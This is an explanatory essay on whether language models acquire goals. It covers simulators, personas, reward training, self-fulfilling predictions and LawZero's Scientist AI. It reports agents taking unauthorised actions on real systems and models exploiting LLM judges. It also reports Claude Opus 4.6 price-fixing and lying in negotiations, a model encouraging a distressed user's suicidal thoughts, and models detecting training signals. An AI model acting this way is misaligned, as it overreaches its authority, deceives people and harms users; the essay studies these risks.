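In 2024 Cohen and colleagues could describe all leading language models as reinforcement learners with a KL penalty, but that is less true of recent research. Dymetman notes that some researchers now drop the penalty because they consider it too restrictive for long chains of reasoning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) sets the default weight on the penalty to zero.

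Without the penalty, the posterior formula no longer applies. If every correct answer earns a reward of 1, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that samples correct answers in the base model's proportions. The outcome therefore depends on the training algorithm and the starting point.

In practice, a model may still stay close to its base model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the standard PPO algorithm already limits how far the model moves at each step, and that adding an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early.

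Restoring the penalty doesn't necessarily fix a bad reward either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* used a language model judge to provide the reward and tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. At every weight, the trained models exploited the judge's weaknesses in similar ways, as measured by a stronger judge.

Some methods also change the prior. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) periodically replaces the reference model in the penalty with the current version of the trained model. If every stage converged, n stages would give the same result as dividing β by n, so the final model would still be a posterior with the original base model as its prior, but a sharper one. In the experiments, the resets worked better than reducing β on the same schedule, which shows that real training does not follow this idealized account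 exactly.

Training on reward also departs from conditioning when the network can't represent the posterior. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates in the example with five answers. One keeps nearly the right proportions among the correct answers and is correct 93% of the time. The other puts 88% of its probability on a single correct answer and is correct 98% of the time. Once β falls below about 0.06, the second scores better on the penalised objective, although it is much further from the base model's distribution over correct answers. Lowering β to get more right answers can therefore reduce variety much more than conditioning would.

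Experiments by Zhang and colleagues allow a rough check of this. Their reward-trained model habitually begins with "Alright", while the base model's openings vary greatly. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on a correct answer should make that opening about 1.3 times as common. The factor could be larger on individual problems, but conditioning alone seems unlikely to turn an occasional opening into a habitual one.

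Reward training also removes teacher forcing, which janus's argument relied on. The network now writes the text, and its weights change according to how that text scores. Any reassurance that teacher forcing provides about base models therefore does not carry over to models trained with reward. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents acting by sampling tokens had taken unauthorised actions against a real company's systems.

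An effect of reward need not be a goal. A model may begin its answers with "Alright" because training reinforced the habit, without representing what the word achieves. An experimenter could test this by telling the model that answers beginning with "Alright" will receive no credit. If the model kept using the word, that would suggest a habit, but if it stopped, that would suggest that it takes some account of the consequences, or at least follows text about them.

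## Agents simulated in the course of generation

People write to persuade, to sell things and to win arguments, so a network that predicts their text well has to predict the behaviour of people with goals. Its rollouts may therefore read as if written by someone with a goal, even if training never rewarded the network for reaching that goal. A few draws can commit a text to an author who wants something, much as "harbour" committed the diary to a sailor.

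### How a rollout settles on one author

Suppose one author in ten is trying to persuade the reader to buy something. At each step of the text, such an author moves towards the sale with probability 0.9, while other authors do so by accident with probability 0.1. Before any text exists, the probability of a step towards the sale is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

If the decoder draws a step towards the sale, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the goal-seeking author from 0.1 to 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The probability of another such step is then also 0.5. If the decoder draws that too, the goal-seeker's probability rises to 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9, and the chance of a third step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.18 for the first.

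Most rollouts go the other way:

| First two steps | Share of rollouts | Probability of the goal-seeker | Chance that the next step is towards the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both towards the sale | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| One towards the sale | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Neither | 0.73 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

The share-weighted average of the probabilities in the third column is 0.1, which equals the prior, as the martingale property requires. In the long run, each rollout settles firmly on either the goal-seeker or the alternative, and about one in ten settles on the goal-seeker. An ideal predictor therefore writes like a goal-seeker at the same rate that goal-seekers produce text.

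This balance holds only if the decoder samples at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of a first step towards the sale falls from 0.18 to about 0.05, and the average belief in the goal-seeker after one step falls from 0.1 to about 0.035. A greedy decoder would never take the first step. But if the prompt already contains two steps towards the sale, a third has a probability of 0.82, and a low temperature raises it further. So a decoder that reshapes the probabilities, as most do, can change how often a simulated agent appears, which premise 3 does not allow for.

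### When a system's own output is evidence

The calculation treats the system's own draws as evidence about who is writing. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain when this is a mistake. Their simplest example is a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize, and a model learns to predict records of the expert's games.

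As a predictor, the model works perfectly. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert has opened box 1, it correctly predicts that the prize is there. Suppose the model then plays the game itself, with no information about where the prize is. It draws box 1 at random and adds this to its record. In every game in its training data, the prize was in the box that was opened, so the model gives winning a probability of 1. It would have done the same after drawing box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

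To avoid it, the system has to treat its own action as an intervention, meaning that something other than the usual causes determined the action. The expert opened box 1 because the prize was there, but the decoder's random number had nothing to do with the prize. Writing θ for the arrangement and do(a) for an action set by intervention, the two calculations are

P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ | a) = 1

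P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ) = 1/2

The second uses the original belief about the arrangement, because the system's own pick provides no evidence about it. The system can still learn from what it finds in the box.

A longer example shows how much damage the mistake can do. One of five options pays with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert picks the best option 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If a system treats its own pick as the expert's, each pick multiplies the odds that this option is the best, relative to any other, by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. The payout then changes the odds by a further factor of 3 or 1/3:

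| Result of the pick | Change in the odds if the pick counts as evidence | Change if it counts as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| It pays | × 18 | × 3 |
| It does not pay | × 2 | × 1/3 |

The deluded system treats its own picks as evidence, so even a failure makes it more confident in the option it picked. In one of three runs by Ortega and colleagues, it picked the same wrong option in 19 of 20 rounds, although only five rounds gave a reward. In another run, it picked a wrong option most of the time. The systems that treated their picks as interventions had mostly settled on the best option by the end of all three runs. Treating picks as interventions is the correct procedure, and it is a form of Thompson sampling.

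Whether a rollout is deluded therefore depends on what the latent variable is. Ortega and colleagues note that opening box 1 would settle where the prize is if the action caused the arrangement, say because a host puts the prize in whichever box the player opens. A story the model invents is similar. It has no real diarist, so once the decoder has drawn "harbour", the model can't be wrong to continue as a sailor. If the diary were real, it would be a delusion for the model to treat its own "harbour" as evidence that the diarist was a sailor.

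The same distinction applies to the author with something to sell. When the model is uncertain about what this fictional author wants, conditioning on earlier draws makes the author persist in a goal, and persistence is one of the features Bratman uses to characterise intentions. When the model is uncertain about the world, such as which product the reader already owns, the same conditioning makes the author overconfident.

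Conversations mix the two cases. Suppose a user asks how to look after a python, and it is unclear whether they mean a snake or have badly worded a question about software. If the model samples an answer about software, it is then likely to assign a higher probability to the user having meant software, because in human conversations the person answering often knows which was meant. The correct posterior would use the user's words and leave out the probability of the model's own reply. The difference is small when the user's words make the meaning clear, and Ortega and colleagues also expect no delusion when no hidden variable influenced the original speakers.

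Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that keeps a model from treating its own guesses as evidence. The system samples an action, the expert then shows what the expert would have done, and the log loss is applied to the expert's answer. Training the Decision-Pretrained Transformer on records of random play had a similar benefit, because the actions carried no information about the task. Ordinary text offers neither random actions nor a way to ask its writers how they would have continued after the model's own words, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues regarded learning from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem. Training on reward includes the model's own output in the context, so it could in principle penalise a model for treating its guesses as evidence.

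### The simulator and what it simulates

janus describes the relation between the network and such authors by analogy with physics. In Conjecture's essay, the network is a "simulator", and the characters and other things in its rollouts are "simulacra". The laws of physics govern people with opposite aims, and also rocks, without sharing anybody's aims. A network can likewise write a story in which two characters work against each other, let one of them fail because the plot calls for it, and drop both when the scene changes. In older discussions of AI agents, the program and the agent were usually the same thing, and janus thinks language models show that this was only an assumption.

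From this, janus derives the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. The argument is that if agents can combine any level of intelligence with any goal, and a system can in principle predict agents, then a good predictor can predict any of them. A model can get better at prediction without its simulated agents getting better at reaching their goals. For example, a good predictor of a clumsy chess player reproduces the player's blunders.

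The thesis concerns what is possible, so it can't be used to predict which agents will appear. That depends on the training text, the prompt and the decoder, as in the example of the sale. The thesis also makes it less reassuring if the network has no goals of its own, because it would then have none that conflict with simulating a dangerous agent.

*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, a reply to janus, objects that the word "simulation" suggests a single definite scene, whereas the network's prediction averages over many possible sources. Given the start of a news story in which US Senator John McCain is bartending at a seedy nightclub, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 assigned a probability of about 90% to the text being from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, but it presumably couldn't identify which Onion writer was responsible. In the sale example, when the goal-seeker has a probability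 of 0.5, the next step comes from a mixture of a salesperson and everyone else, and no single simulated author exists yet.

In the comments, a defender of the frame replied that a simulator was always supposed to cover a distribution of possible worlds that narrows as the text grows, and the critic agreed that this was what janus meant. Another defender argued that the word "predictor" also has a drawback, because it leads people to forget about the characters and ask whether GPT is an agent that wants to predict well. This part of the disagreement is mostly about terminology.

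The second objection is stronger. A network can predict human text very well and still generate text that no human would write. Suppose a good model is modified to assign 1% probability at every step to a token that never occurs in real text. Its loss rises by only about 0.01 per token. But a 1,000-token rollout has a 99.996% chance of containing that token, and nothing in the training data determines what the model does after that.

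In some cases a network could behave differently during generation without raising its training loss. Suppose every training text begins with a cryptographic hash of what follows, which is easy to compute from the text but practically impossible to reverse. A network with limited computing power couldn't write a hash and then generate a text that matches it. But it could detect the mismatch, which never occurs in training, and from then on produce any output without affecting its loss.

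A perfect predictor would avoid both problems, since its rollouts would have exactly the same distribution as the data. For real networks, the claim that one rollout in ten will settle on the goal-seeker is approximate, and it gets less reliable as the text gets longer. That fits the tests by Falck and colleagues, in which longer rollouts deviated from Bayesian behaviour more often.

### Evidence that models infer a persona

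*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the latent characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that stay the same across everything one speaker writes. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona, because the persona and the situation together predict what they will write. A persona is one kind of latent variable, and the hypothesis that models learn to infer personas goes back to Andreas (2022) and janus.

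One source of evidence is activation steering. Researchers average a network's internal activity over texts that show a trait, do the same for texts that don't, and take the difference, called a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the network's activity while it runs makes the trait more or less pronounced. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied vectors for four traits in the language model OLMo-3. It found that they already existed after 0.22% of pretraining and mostly still worked on the model after post-training. So the network forms these vectors while learning to predict text, long before anyone trains it to be an assistant.

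Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how activation steering combines with evidence in the prompt. Their paper, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treats examples in the prompt as evidence for a persona and steering as a change in the persona's prior. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and five personas that post-training normally suppresses, including psychopathy and narcissism. For each persona, the model had to say whether it would make each of 1,000 statements. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier exchanges with answers that fitted the persona.

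According to their model, the log of the odds in favour of the persona is

log odds = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

where b represents the prior, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and α are fitted constants. With invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, an unsteered model would need 16 examples before the persona became more likely than not, since √16 = 4. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds would cut this to four examples, and steering that subtracts 2 would raise it to 36. Behaviour changes suddenly near that point, because the probability rises steeply when the log odds pass zero.

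The fitted model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's average answers at steering strengths left out of the fitting, and 0.97 with the actual number of examples needed. This is strong evidence that the two influences add up in the way described, but less specific evidence for Bayesian inference, because any account in which both influences add to the log odds would give the same curves. An exact Bayesian would also count every independent example in full (α = 0), whereas the fitted model gives later examples less weight.

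Bigelow and colleagues report other limits. They tested only one way of making steering vectors, which usually worked in just one or a few layers and had no clear effect on some models. Their model also fits averages better than individual answers. Agreeing with a narcissist's statements is also different from pursuing a narcissist's goals over a long text.

A model's persona can also shift during an ordinary conversation. Anthropic describes a study, *The Assistant Axis* (2026), that recorded the internal activity of three openly available models while they played 275 characters. The study identified a direction in this activity that measures how much a model is behaving as its usual assistant. In one conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the assistant end of this direction and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.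 Keeping the activity within a normal range along the direction mitigated the behaviour. The drift resembles a rollout settling on a different author, although the user's messages supplied much of the evidence for that author.

### Training examples as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea from prompts to post-training. It proposes that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this view, a training example is evidence about what sort of character would give the response it contains.

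The best support for accounts on which language models simulate agents comes from surprising cases of generalisation. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write code with security holes, and its outputs began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, though the code mentioned no such wishes. A person who secretly plants security holes is more likely than average to be malicious, so a network that infers a character from the code would generalise in this way.

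The explanation also predicts when the effect should disappear. Suppose, with invented figures, that a malicious programmer writes insecure code with probability 0.9 and an honest one with probability 0.01. One example of insecure code then multiplies the odds of malice by 90. If the user asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both programmers might supply it with probability 0.9, and the example would leave the odds unchanged. When researchers added such requests to the training prompts, the broader misbehaviour disappeared.

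Wang and colleagues found a mechanism in GPT-4o that fits this account. A pattern of internal activity that appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters became stronger in the misbehaving versions. They could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by adjusting this pattern.

A more direct test gives less support. If a model predicts what its character would do, it should act on the character's beliefs even when they are false. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (April 2026) describes training Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents claiming that "Qwen3" believes something false. The model then acted on the false belief moderately when doing so was harmless, and much less when it would harm the user. When the claim appeared only in the prompt, the model did not act on it at all. A pure predictor of the character should have acted on the belief in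 every case, unless it had reason to doubt the claim about Qwen3.

### Does the goal stay inside the character?

A simple way to test whether a goal belongs to a simulated agent or to the network is to look at what the network writes for the other characters. If only a simulated chess player has the goal of winning, the network should write equally good moves for the opponent, but if the network itself has the goal of making that player win, the opponent might start making mistakes that help the player.

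In a test of this kind, Marks and colleagues wrote a user message saying that a coin flip, supposedly fair, would decide between two tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers one of the tasks, such as a probability problem, and dislikes the other, such as helping to poison a city's water. The message stops just before the result, and the network has to continue it in the user's voice, not the Assistant's.

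In this example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the coin flip result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. It favoured the liked task across 50 versions of the example, which paired each of five liked tasks with each of five disliked ones and swapped heads and tails. Its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. So the base model behaved like a predictor with no stake in the outcome, while something from post-training affected text outside the Assistant's turns.

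Marks and colleagues describe a range of explanations. At one extreme, the network has acquired preferences of its own and only acts the part of the Assistant. They call this the "shoggoth" view, after a fictional alien creature often drawn with a friendly mask in cartoons about AI. The "operating system" view, at the other extreme, is that the network runs characters but has no goals of its own, and the Assistant's traits have merely carried over into other text. The network may also have learned to predict stories in which events go the Assistant's way. A simpler possible explanation of the poison example is that training against harmful content made the network avoid text that leads towards it, whoever is speaking.

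The coin test can't distinguish between these explanations, but it is evidence against the strictest version of the operating-system view, in which a post-trained network still only predicts the kind of text it saw in pretraining. Other observations make a single overriding goal seem unlikely. For example, when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file instead of a poem.

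Some effects may come from how a network switches between characters, rather than from a character's intentions or a scheming network. In an example from the same essay, a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Post-training rewards the network for answering questions well but denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate Alice lying, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system misleads its users although no character lies, so looking for deceit in the characters' psychology would miss the problem.

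Anthropic says it is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it explains everything. Marks and colleagues think it could explain less as post-training grows. Networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning have become superhuman at chess and Go without any human games to imitate, so any goals they have didn't come from simulating a person.

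### Does it matter whose goal it is?

Even if the operating-system view is right and every goal belongs to a simulated character, a critic can ask what difference that makes, since a scam by a simulated swindler harms the victim just as much. janus cites a version of this point by the writer Veedrac, that a model's output can be as deadly as a hostile agent's even if the model doesn't care about the consequences. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Real customers would have paid the higher prices whether the goal belonged to the Assistant or the network.

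In *FAQ*, porby answers the same objection from an imaginary questioner by arguing that the source of a capability matters, because two systems can behave identically on one task and very differently on others. A predictor prompted to play superhuman chess will beat people, and so will a machine with unlimited computing power that searches for the sequence of actions least likely to lose. The predictor is imitating a player, and asking it for strong chess doesn't remove the rest of what it has learned about how players behave. The search ranks actions only by the chance of losing, so nothing steers it away from other effects, however bad.

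Porby accepts much of the critic's case. A predictor trained or prompted to produce only catastrophic sequences will produce a catastrophe, and porby expects that optimising a simulated agent hard and carelessly would also end badly. A system trained to predict one particular human in every situation would be no more goal agnostic than that human. But porby claims that people have to do something to get a dangerous agent out of a broad predictor, whereas a powerful optimiser with a badly specified goal is dangerous as soon as it starts.

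The two sides are mostly talking about different things. The critic is right about a single rollout, and Porby is right about what happens under other prompts. Once the text in the earlier example contains two steps towards the sale, the next step has a probability of 0.82, and the reader faces the same sales pitch whether the goal belongs to the simulated salesperson or to the network. If the user starts again with an empty context, the probability returns to 0.18, whereas a goal that belonged to the network would still be there. Someone who wants to stop a simulated salesperson can delete the conversation, but stopping a network with the same goal would require changing its weights.

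How much protection this gives depends on how people use the system. Porby's argument relies on the network's wide variety of behaviour, but companies deliberately narrow that variety when they train one character to appear in nearly every conversation. If a system also saves notes on its work and reads them at the start of the next session, deleting a conversation no longer removes the evidence that made the model simulate a particular agent. A character's goal could then last almost as long as one built into the weights, even if the network is only predicting what the character would do.

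## Whether a predictor can acquire ends of its own

If a base model had a goal of its own, distinct from the goals of the characters it simulates, that goal would have to come from training on log loss. The network might learn to influence events so that its predictions come true, or it might predict well while pursuing something else.

### Why pretraining does not reward steering

A network that wanted to predict well would have a reason to steer a text towards passages that are easy to predict, but favouring the words that lead to them doesn't lower its training loss, because somebody has already written the text. Suppose two next words are equally likely in the training data. After one of them the text becomes repetitive, and the network's total log loss on the rest is 2 nats. After the other the text is varied, and the total is 10. If the network gives each word a probability of 0.5,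 its loss is 0.69 on that word and an average of 6 on the rest. If it instead gives 0.9 to the word that leads to easy text, its average loss on that word rises to 1.20, and the average on the rest stays at 6.

If the network's own draws decided how the passage continued, the average loss on the rest would fall to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8, which would easily offset the extra loss on one word. As porby notes in *FAQ*, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions over a whole episode could therefore produce a network with the goal of predicting well. Teacher forcing provides no such offset, and janus's argument in Conjecture's essay is based on this.

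Later positions in a transformer draw on the internal activity at earlier ones, so training can shape earlier computation by rewarding the network for storing information that later predictions will use. But this does not change the text itself.

The argument covers a single training run, but developers also choose between versions of a model. If they released several versions and kept the one whose forecasts most often came true, a version that made its forecasts come true would have an advantage. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) rules out this kind of selection in its design for a predictor without goals.

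### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose a forecaster publishes an estimate of the risk of a bank run. If the estimate is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the actual risk is 10%. If it is 50% or more, many depositors rush to withdraw their money and the actual risk is 98%.

| Announced risk | Actual risk after the announcement | Expected log loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
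| 30% | 10% | 0.441 |
| 54% | 98% | 0.619 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.098 |

Both 10% and 98% are accurate forecasts, because announcing either one makes it the true risk of a run. The expected score is better at 98% only because the outcome is more certain. A system that chose its announcement to get the best expected score would announce 98% and so cause the run, even if it didn't care about banks. If it only reported its beliefs, it would have no reason to prefer either figure.

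The second system can still do harm, because it has to announce something. If it thinks itself equally likely to announce 10% or 98%, it might average the two and publish 54%, which starts a panic. Retraining on the outcome would then move its announcement to 98%, where it would stay. If it had started at 30%, retraining would have moved it to 10%. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, in *Performative Prediction* (2020), distinguish predictions that are stable under such retraining from those that are optimal once their effects count. Here both accurate announcements are stable, but only 98% is optimal. Retraining can therefore lead to a bank run even though the system never compared the two outcomes.

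*Conditioning Predictive Models* raises the same problem for language models. Pretraining does not train a network to choose between self-fulfilling predictions, so the loss does not determine which one it will make. Porby accepts that such predictions are free to vary in principle, but expects the prompt to narrow them in nearly every case. On this view, a network would favour harmful predictions under many prompts only if something had already biased it towards them. This is a fair reply to the worry about a consistent hidden aim, but it helps less with a single forecast that millions of people read, because one bad sample is enough to cause harm.

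Changing the scoring rule cannot remove the problem. If a rule makes honest reporting strictly the best policy, the expected score for an honest report is a strictly convex function of the probability, so some honest reports must score better than others. Squared error, for example, gives an expected penalty of 0.09 when the probability is 10% and about 0.02 when it is 98%, so it also favours the run.

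Another remedy is to hide a random share of the forecasts until the outcome is known, and to train only on those. The forecaster then learns to predict the risk of a bank run if nobody sees the forecast. This removes the reward for causing a run, but the published figure may be wrong. Suppose the risk is 90% unless the central bank steps in, which cuts it to 5%, and the central bank steps in whenever the published forecast is 50% or more. The forecaster correctly gives 90% for the unread case. Publishing that figure is a useful warning because it prompts the central bank to act, but the actual risk is then 5%.

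Bengio and colleagues separate the prediction from the announcement. They treat an announcement as an intervention, as Ortega and colleagues did with a system's own actions, and ask the predictor what would follow from each possible one. An announcement q is consistent if

q = P(run | do(announce q))

A separate program picks among the consistent announcements using criteria that people can inspect. If the criterion is a lower risk of harm, the program announces 10%.

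In the central bank example, no announcement is consistent, and for such cases Bengio and colleagues suggest the one that comes closest. Announcing a 49% risk leaves the actual risk at 90%, a gap of 41 points, while announcing 50% brings help and lowers the risk to 5%, a gap of 45. The rule would therefore select the announcement that leaves the bank likely to fail, so the program would need a safety criterion that overrides it. Somebody has to choose between announcements based on their effects, and the design lets people check that choice.

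### Agents among the hypotheses

An accurate Bayesian predictor might also steer events because some of its hypotheses contain reasoners who want to steer them. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in 2016 about a predictor with a universal prior, which covers computer programs and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Cohen and colleagues' theorem about imitation uses the same prior.

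Some short programs describe universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings might develop in some of them. These beings could work out that someone elsewhere relies on a universal prior, and write out the data they expect that person to see. A program that simulates their universe and outputs what they wrote would then be one explanation of the data. The beings would predict accurately until an important decision depended on the next prediction, and then give whatever answer served their ends.

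The program for this explanation need not be longer than the program for the ordinary one, though the explanation sounds far more complicated. The ordinary explanation has to specify the laws of physics and where in the universe the data come from, such as a particular camera. The rival has to specify the laws of another universe, where in it the beings write, and which data they are imitating. If they attend only to data that affect important decisions, the description of which data they imitate could be short.

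Suppose, with invented figures, that the two sets of laws are equally long and that the ordinary explanation needs 60 bits to locate the camera. The rival needs 40 bits to locate the beings' output and 10 to pick out one of about a thousand important data streams. It is therefore 10 bits shorter and starts with 1,024 times the weight of the ordinary explanation. If the beings were interested in about a billion streams, picking one would take 30 bits, and the rival would start with 1/1,024 of the ordinary explanation's weight. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

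This argument faces several objections. The beings would have to know about a user they cannot observe, predict that user's data and care about the result. Groups with opposed aims might also compete for the same influence. A false prediction would reduce the beings' credibility. Because a Bayesian predictor's total extra loss has a limit, they could not mislead it indefinitely, though one lie at the right moment might achieve their aim. Finally, the universal prior does not account for how long a program takes to run. A program that simulates a universe until a civilisation arises and works out what happens in ours would probably take much longer than one that simulates ours directly, so a prior that penalised running time would tend to favour the direct simulation.

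This argument is of doubtful relevance to trained networks. Nobody can compute a universal prior. A language model does far too little computing per token to simulate a civilisation, and training adjusts one set of weights instead of comparing all programs. Still, accurate inference doesn't guarantee harmless output when some plausible explanations of the data involve agents with a stake in what the predictor outputs. A language model that assigns some probability to the text having a scheming author is a milder case, and there too the ends belong to an agent that the predictor models.

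### What low loss leaves open

A network with a low loss might contain only machinery for prediction, or it might contain a process that pursues some other end and predicts well in training because that keeps its weights from changing. If the two give the same probabilities on the training text, log loss cannot distinguish them. A small difference could also go unnoticed. If a network behaved differently in one context in a billion, and its loss rose by 10 nats each time, its average loss would rise by 0.00000001 nats.

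To behave differently after training, a network needs some sign that training is over, and a date later than any in its data might be enough. Another possible sign is the absence of dropout, a training technique that randomly blanks out parts of a network's internal activity. Researchers at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, imitated dropout at one sentence of a text and asked models with 8 to 32 billion weights which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy, and they could learn from examples in the prompt to distinguish dropout from random noise. The researchers discuss whether this could let a network detect that it is being trained. However, the models were answering a direct question, so the results are not evidence that they use the signal unprompted, and developers who train without dropout do not produce it.

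Porby agrees that a network with a hidden goal is possible but doubts that training would produce one. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so a goal would have to appear before the network could hide it, and the goal would make some predictions worse. For example, a network might learn to predict one player of ordinary chess and one of antichess. If the antichess preference for losing pieces affects its predictions in an ordinary game, the network predicts the wrong move, and training weakens the preference in that context. Each preference therefore becomes tied to the contexts where it improves prediction. Training on broader data provides more of these corrections.

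Porby also argues that current architectures leave little spare room between input and output, so training tends to repurpose capacity that doesn't help prediction. On inputs far from the training data, porby expects mostly noise, perhaps with isolated pockets of agent-like behaviour, and sees no reason for these to share a goal. A single goal across all of them would need a hidden optimiser that already controlled all of the model's behaviour.

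Porby thinks a predictor would most likely acquire ends of its own through an internal general-purpose optimiser that is the best tool for prediction and is easy to redirect. Many predictions would come to rely on this optimiser. Its target might then switch from prediction to something else, with prediction as a means, too quickly for training to reverse the change. Porby strongly doubts that the best predictor would contain such an optimiser, that the switch could be so fast, and that the network would still predict equally well afterwards.

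This reply is more convincing about goals that affect predictions during training than about goals that stay inactive. An inactive goal doesn't make any predictions worse, so the only reason for training to remove it is that it uses capacity. Training also has tendencies that the loss does not explain. For example, the networks that Raventós and colleagues trained on many tasks moved towards ridge regression even though another estimator had a lower training loss.

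Marks and colleagues' coin-flip test is a little direct evidence for porby's view, since the base model typically favoured neither result. But it is only one test of a few preferences, and porby claims that predictive loss is a good starting point, not that it guarantees a network without goals.

### Scientist AI

LawZero is trying to build a predictor that has no ends of its own and does not imitate people who have them. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, and his colleagues proposed the design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, 2025). The system would have no built-in situational awareness and no persistent goals. It would estimate the probabilities of events, whereas a language model estimates the probabilities of descriptions of events.

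To see the difference, suppose a company sells a pill that has a prior probability of 0.01 of curing colds. The company would advertise it as a cure with probability 0.9 if it worked and 0.8 if it didn't. A good language model continuing the advertisement should claim a cure with probability 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.801. The probability that the pill works, given that the company made the claim, is 0.009 / 0.801, or about 0.011. Scientist AI is supposed to give the second figure when someone asks whether the pill works.

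To make this possible, the developers would first rewrite the training data so that most sentences become records that a particular source said something at a particular time. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would count as facts. The system must treat the truth of a source's claim as a latent variable that may help explain why the source made it. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, this gives the predictor no incentive to imitate deceptive or self-preserving text.

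The method depends on the network learning the difference between "the pill works" and "people say the pill works", even in fields where it rarely observes the facts directly. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn this because a single fact can explain many people's claims more compactly than a separate explanation for each. They present this as an assumption that experiments should test.

The project produced mostly theory in 2026. In *The Scientist AI*, published in March, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) described agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the available ways of acting). They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. Bengio and colleagues followed in July with the formal safety case. Its main requirement, consequence invariance, is that training must not favour a predictor because of what its answers bring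 about.

They define this requirement by symmetry. If two sets of possible futures are interchangeable given the prior and the past, swapping them should make no difference to training. In one of their examples, a number moves left or right at random, and the system's published forecasts affect the odds. A predictor that pulled the number towards +5 from both sides would violate the symmetry between left and right, but one that pulled it towards 0 would not, so the definition doesn't exclude every kind of steering. The symmetry also doesn't apply directly to a bank run and an ordinary day, because they are not equally likely in advance.

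A surrounding program would also withhold any answer that raised the log odds of a specified harm too far above their level if the system gave no answer. If the risk of a bank run is 10% when the system stays silent, announcing 98% raises the log odds by 6.1, while announcing 10% leaves them unchanged. But the program gets its estimates of harm from the predictor, so a predictor that consistently underestimated harm could defeat it. The central theorem limits how often training produces such a predictor:

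P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is short once C is assumed to exist, so the strength of the guarantee depends mostly on whether C and R are small, and nobody can compute either directly.

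To suggest how small R might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each. The predictor would have to wrongly approve all 10,000 turns. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^−20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, which would be implausible for a neural network because a single internal bias towards underestimating psychological harm could cause all the errors. If one network in a million had that bias, about one in a million would make all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors barely affect the loss.

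The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimate of harm, so it would not show whether that posterior gave weight to agents of the kind Christiano describes. His argument applies more closely to Scientist AI than to a language model, because Scientist AI's ideal prior covers causal models of any length and gives more weight to short ones. Bengio and colleagues expect harmful mechanisms to have little weight in such a prior, but they leave open whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

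*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that the system would have the same alignment failures as an agent, and questions how it could predict the world without modelling itself. The 2026 version must predict the effects of its own announcements, which answers part of the objection but also gives the system some of the self-knowledge that the 2025 proposal was meant to exclude.

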